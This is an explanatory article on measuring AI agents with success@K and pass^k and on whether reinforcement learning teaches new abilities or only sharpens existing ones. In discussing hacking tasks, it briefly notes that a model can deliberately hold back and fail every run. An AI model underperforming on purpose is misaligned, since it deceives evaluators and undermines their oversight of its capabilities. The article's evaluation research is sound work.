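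Finish rate is uninformative when an agent cannot end a run itself, as in this experiment. Submitting an answer did not end a run, and without feedback a run continued until it used up its tokens or a second model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent. The agent's finish rate would therefore be zero however well it did.

Many agents also stopped producing new answers before they ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of unsolved runs ended with the agent repeating its answers. More tokens probably wouldn't have helped those runs much, but a hint or a different scaffold might have.

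Success@K measured on independent attempts can also understate what a model achieves when its agents share what they learn as they work, even when K is very large. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents per task. Ten teams of ten collaborating agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 long tasks.

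### Too little variety, poor tools and broken tasks

Running an agent K times adds little if it does nearly the same thing each time. Suppose a task has two plausible approaches and only the less obvious one works. If the agent chooses that approach in 1% of runs at a low temperature and in 20% at a higher one, success@10 rises from 10% to 89%. But a high temperature can also cause more mistakes, and the best setting differs between models. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, temperature 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's scores but not Devstral-2's.

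Faults in the scaffold or the environment affect the scores differently depending on whether they occur at random or in every run. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time when its tools work has a pass^5 of 33%. If a random fault ruins half of its runs, its pass^5 falls to 1%, but its success@5 is still 92%. If a necessary tool is missing from every run, both scores are zero for any K.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of both kinds from the records of agents' runs. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of all failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, errors and ambiguities in the tasks lowered measured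 pass^5 by nearly half.

A tool error makes the score understate an agent's ability only if the tool is broken, missing or badly explained. Evaluators therefore have to sort tool errors by cause, usually by reading the records of the runs.

A model can also fail a hacking task that it could do because it refuses or stops working on it. If the agent ends the run itself, a refusal raises its finish rate. Testing with safeguards off, as AISI did on Zero Energy, measures ability better, while testing with them on shows what the public version will do. A model that holds back on purpose can fail every run, so more runs may not reveal what it can do.

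If no run succeeds, the task itself may be impossible. Anthropic advises that with the best current models, a pass@100 of 0% usually means the task is broken. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a script without giving a file path, but its tests checked only a particular path, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail. If one task in ten is impossible, success@K cannot exceed 90% at any K.

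Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes the grader, which shows that the task is solvable. The grader may still reject other good solutions. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

A score of zero is harder to interpret on tasks at the limit of what models can do, because evaluators choose these tasks expecting most models to fail. Another model's success can help show that the task is possible. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on it are unlikely to be due to an impossible task.

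## When training raises these scores, has the agent learned to solve new problems?

When reinforcement learning raises an agent's pass@1, the agent may have learned to do new tasks, or it may succeed more often on tasks it already solved occasionally. Pass@1 cannot be used to tell these cases apart, because an agent that fails a task in all ten runs may still be able to solve it occasionally. Success@K looks better suited to the question because it gives the original agent many chances at each task.

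### Curves that cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for language models that answer in a single response. The training rewarded a model when an automatic check found its answer correct. The models before and after training attempted problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

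The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. In one experiment, longer training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256 on the mathematics problems used for training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

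Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no new ones, which other researchers call sharpening. The lists of solved problems support this conclusion. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original solved all but one of those. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions stayed ahead of its original at every k.

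Sharpening also fits how this training works, since a group of attempts that all fail gives the model nothing to reinforce.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Training raises this to 50% on nine-tenths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The trained model leads by 45% to 10% at k = 1, but the original overtakes it at k = 22 and leads by 99.5% to 90% at k = 50. If the chance on the remaining problems fell to 0.1% instead of zero, the trained model would still score only 90.5% at k = 50, even though it could solve every problem. A crossing therefore shows that success on some problems has become rarer, but not necessarily impossible.

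The argument also assumes that correct answers come from sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, so lucky guesses explain little of its success there.

However, the crossing is less universal than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper compared six training algorithms on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%) than the original model (96.2%).

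### Which crossings are real

Chance and token limits can also make curves cross. Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing, because neighbouring values of pass@k reuse the same answers. His test requires statistical evidence that the trained model leads at some k and trails at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, one narrowly passed, but none did after a correction for the number of tests.

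Differences in finish rate explain some of the conflicting results. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers before training and 12.2% after, and the trained version stayed ahead up to k = 64. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, those shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the original model overtook the trained version. In a more extreme case, an original model failed to finish 78% of its answers, and two trained versions stayed ahead at every k up to 128. A trained model can therefore keep its lead at large k partly because it has learned to finish its answers.

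When Yang allowed 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems, some trained models still scored higher than their original at low k and lower at high k. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters led their original by 7.6 and 11.4 points at k = 1 but trailed it by about 2 points at k = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

The losses came from a small group of problems. The original model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. In general, training helped with hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the original model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It still failed on most of these when given the beginning of a correct solution. Training can therefore improve results on most hard problems and still lower pass@k at large k.

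### Adding a turn limit

For agents, the comparison also depends on the turn limit, so researchers use Pass@(K,T), the chance of success within K runs of at most T turns each. A turn is one action and the environment's reply. If $p_i(T)$ is the chance that one run at task $i$ succeeds within T turns,

$$\text{Pass@}(K,T)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-\left(1-p_i(T)\right)^K\right].$$

Evaluators estimate it from $n$ runs at each turn limit, with the same formula as for success@K.

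Changing the turn limit T can reverse which agent scores higher. Suppose the original agent succeeds 20% of the time, always within three turns. The trained agent succeeds within three turns only 15% of the time, but it can repair its mistakes and reaches 50% within ten turns. If each agent gets eight runs of three turns, the chance of at least one success is 83% for the original and 73% for the trained agent. Raising the limit to ten turns leaves the original at 83% but lifts the trained agent to 99.6%.

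Zhai and colleagues also use the measure to define new ability. A task lies within an agent's "capability boundary" at T if the agent has any chance of solving it within T turns. Training expands the boundary if it adds a task that the original agent could not solve with any number of runs.

### A small test with a search tool

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. Some questions required comparing two things that the agent could look up separately. Others were "bridge" questions, like the one about the film director's nationality, in which one search depends on another. They trained a second version of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions. They then ran each agent 64 times on each of 100 test questions of each type, with up to five searches per run.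 The test also included 100 mathematics problems without the search tool.

| Questions | Original solved | Imitation solved | Reinforcement learning solved | Solved only after reinforcement learning | Solved only by original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns compare the original agent with the one trained by reinforcement learning. On bridge questions, the original was slightly ahead with one run, 36.3% to 33.5%. The curves crossed near K = 4, and the trained agent led by 4 percentage points at K = 64. This widening lead is the opposite of the pattern in single-answer mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues took it as evidence of new ability.

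The numbers are too small to establish that. Only one agent solved each of six questions, and if either agent were equally likely to be the one that did, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would happen 22% of the time. Training had no overall effect on the mathematics problems, yet three went from unsolved to solved and three others did the reverse. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger, since nine bridge questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation.

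Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is also close to sharpening. They say training made the agent more likely to use strategies that the original already used and that more often led to a correct answer. Training had not taught the agent to chain more searches together, since both the original and the trained agent gained little after two searches.

### More tasks and tighter limits

In a larger study, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026; not the Zhu team that audited agent benchmarks) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five kinds of task: writing programs with feedback from tests, calling software tools, querying databases, working at a command line, and playing FrozenLake. With the full turn limit, the trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as K rose to 128, and this held for three training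 algorithms.

The lead depended on having enough turns. The table shows success within eight runs for the 4-billion-parameter model on four of the tasks.

| Task | Full limit (turns) | Original, quarter of limit | Trained, quarter of limit | Original, full limit | Trained, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming | 10 | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
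| Tool calls | 24 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries | 10 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

When the agents had only a quarter of the turns, the trained models lost their lead on database queries and did worse than the original models on the other three tasks. On the programming tasks, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.5%, compared with 42.8% for the original. A short limit makes some FrozenLake and tool-call tasks impossible for any agent. But an agent can in principle solve the programming and database tasks in a single turn, so impossible tasks do not explain the pattern.

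To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both agents in the same situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. In FrozenLake they calculated the exact value of every move, and in programming they counted the tests each program passed. The trained agent's next action was better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of programming situations.

The result changed when the agents started from a mistake. Zhu and colleagues moved the FrozenLake agent away from the goal or used a small model to damage the program. The trained agent's next action was better than the original's in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of programming cases. When both agents continued from these mistakes to the end, the trained agent succeeded 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the original, and 38.5% of the time in programming, compared with 22.9%. In tool calling, it corrected a failed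 call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original.

This suggests that the agents had mainly learned to recover from errors, which takes extra turns. But the artificial mistakes may differ from the ones agents make on their own. A low score for a single step may also mislead, because an agent might submit a rough program on purpose to see which tests fail.

Reinforcement learning does not have to cause this weakness at tight limits. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents with turn limits that varied at random between 10% and 100% of the maximum. With a quarter of the turns, the smaller model's programming score rose to 38.1%, above the original model's 34.0%, and with the full limit it reached 61.2%. On FrozenLake, agents trained with two of the three algorithms kept a lead at tight limits even without this change.

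### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys*, published in October 2026, examines the gain in pass@1 by comparing 20 publicly released models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. The trained models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight answers per physics or mathematics problem under fixed token limits. The study did not test agents with tools.

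The study divides a change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the part that comes from the model reaching an answer before its tokens run out. Reliability comes from its answers being right more often when it finishes. Reach comes from problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

The split extends the identity that the success rate equals the finish rate times the success rate among finished runs. It sets aside the problems that the original model always finished and always got wrong, and $w$ is the share of problems that remain. On the remaining problems, the original model has finish rate $f$ and success rate $s$ among finished runs, and the trained model has $f'$ and $s'$.

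Two further quantities capture the problems that only one model solves. The trained model's correct answers to the problems set aside, divided by the number of answers it gave to all problems, are $g$. The reverse quantity, $m$, counts the original's correct answers to problems that the trained model always finished and always got wrong, again as a share of all its answers. The three parts are then

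$$\begin{aligned}
\text{finishing} &= w(f'-f)s',\\
\text{reliability} &= wf(s'-s)+m,\\
\text{reach} &= g-m,
\end{aligned}$$

and they add up exactly to the change in pass@1. Subtracting $m$ from reach allows for luck, since either model can miss a problem eight times and still be able to solve it.

Take an invented set of four problems, with eight answers to each:

| Problem | Original: finished | Original: correct | Trained: finished | Trained: correct |
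|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Pass@1 rises from 9/32 to 16/32, a gain of 21.9 points. Problem 3 is the one to set aside, so $w$ is 3/4. On the other three, the original finished 20 of 24 answers and got 9 of those 20 right, while the trained model finished all 24 and got 14 right. From problems 3 and 4, $g$ is 2/32 and $m$ is 1/32. Therefore

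$$\begin{aligned}
\text{finishing} &= \tfrac34\left(1-\tfrac{20}{24}\right)\tfrac{14}{24}=7.3\text{ points},\\
\text{reliability} &= \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{20}{24}\left(\tfrac{14}{24}-\tfrac{9}{20}\right)+\tfrac1{32}=11.5\text{ points},\\
\text{reach} &= \tfrac2{32}-\tfrac1{32}=3.1\text{ points}.
\end{aligned}$$

The total is exact, but how it is divided between finishing and reliability is partly a convention. On problem 1, finishing more answers added four correct ones, which raised the score by 12.5 points. The formula attributes only 7.3 of those points to finishing because it uses the average success rate across problems. In real data, the newly finished problems are often harder than average, which makes reliability look too low. *What Outcome RL Buys* therefore also measures reliability on only the problems that both models nearly always finish.

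With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in finishing made up 82% of the combined size of the changes in finishing and reliability, counting both gains and losses. The share was 71% in physics and 92% on MATH-500. The original models often caught up when given more tokens. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the originals 44% at that limit, but the originals reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

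When the original already finished most of its answers, the improvement came mainly from reliability. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the original finished at least 93% of its physics answers under the token limit used in training. Reliability added 3.2 points on average in these pairs, and finishing added 0.2.

Reach was never more than 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. The paper also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In 121 of these cases, the original model got 56 more attempts at the problem, and it succeeded in 87. When both models answered the problems in the other 34 cases again, only three cases showed a real difference in physics. In the rest, the difference disappeared on repetition or was due to the form of the answer. The remaining 23 cases were read without further attempts, and two more showed a real difference, making five of the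 144.

Reach measures how much newly solved problems add to pass@1, so it can be small even if there are many of them. Suppose the trained model solved each new problem in one of eight attempts, and the original model solved no problems that the trained model didn't. A reach of 2.1 points would then mean that about 17% of the problems were newly solved.

The trained models also held up better on a harder physics set. After both models in each of 19 trained and original pairs made 24 more attempts, there were 162 cases where only the trained model had solved a problem and 70 where only the original had. The evidence supports the paper's conclusion that new ability was rare, but not that there was none.

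### Does a long task turn sharpening into new ability?

The results for single answers and for agents may be compatible. Suppose a task has 60 stages, and an agent completes each one, including any repairs, 80% of the time. It completes the task about once in 650,000 runs, so its success@128 is 0.02%. If training raises the rate per stage to 95%, the agent completes the task in 4.6% of runs, and its success@128 rises to 99.8%. This would look like a new ability to an evaluator, even though the original agent could already do every stage.

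Zhu and colleagues found that the original model gave the trained model's individual actions nearly the same probability as its own, but it gave the complete successful runs a far lower probability than the trained model did. Reinforcement learning may therefore help agents combine familiar actions into long runs that they would otherwise almost never complete.

Training through interaction with an environment might enable an agent to solve problems the original model could not, as Yue and colleagues themselves suggested, but it does not guarantee this. In the Sokoban experiment by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning raised an agent's pass@1 but lowered its pass@8.

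The trained agent's lead, which lasts up to K = 128, could also disappear at larger K. In a controlled experiment with mathematics problems, Yang found that four trained models fell behind their original model only near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. The curves may cross more than once, and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves an upper limit on the number of crossings.

### Can a finite K show that an ability is absent?

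An agent that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a per-run success probability as high as 0.3%, by the same 95% bound used for ten failures. No finite K is therefore enough to prove that the original agent had no chance of success.

More attempts would not fully solve the problem, because the definition is too broad. A language model that samples its words has some tiny chance of producing almost any text, so nearly every solvable task would lie within its capability boundary. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random words would eventually form a correct solution, and they rely on numbers of attempts that are practical for a researcher to run. Whether an ability is new then becomes a matter of degree. An agent whose success rate on a task rises from one in a million to one in ten has only sharpened its behaviour by the strict definition, but people can now use it for a task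 where it was useless before.

Eight attempts are very few for this purpose, but using so few mostly biases the results against the conclusion of *What Outcome RL Buys*. An original model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. If the trained model then solves the problem, training will wrongly appear to have added a new ability. Extra attempts revealed most of these errors.

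### Is finishing in time an ability?

A user with a fixed budget benefits when an agent finishes more often and gets the task right. ProRL v2, one of the 20 trained models, finished 99% of its physics answers within 8,000 tokens, compared with 45% for the original model. Its pass@1 rose by 17.8 points, entirely because it finished more often. *What Outcome RL Buys* acknowledges that choosing an approach and committing to it is also a skill.

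But the gain does not show that the model can solve problems the original could not. If the original solves the same problems when given more tokens, training has reduced the number of tokens the model needs. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite effect in their study, where agents solved more tasks after training but often needed a higher turn limit for the improvement to appear. To find out whether training added new ability, an evaluator should therefore test the original agent with a larger budget as well as with more runs.

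This test can also reveal gains that the three-part split hides. If the original model never solves a problem but leaves at least one of its eight answers unfinished, the split counts any improvement as finishing or reliability. These problems accounted for about a third of the gain for three models trained under tight limits, including ProRL v2. The trained models solved such a problem in 84 cases. With 64,000 tokens, the original models solved 37 of these but still failed all eight attempts at the other 47.
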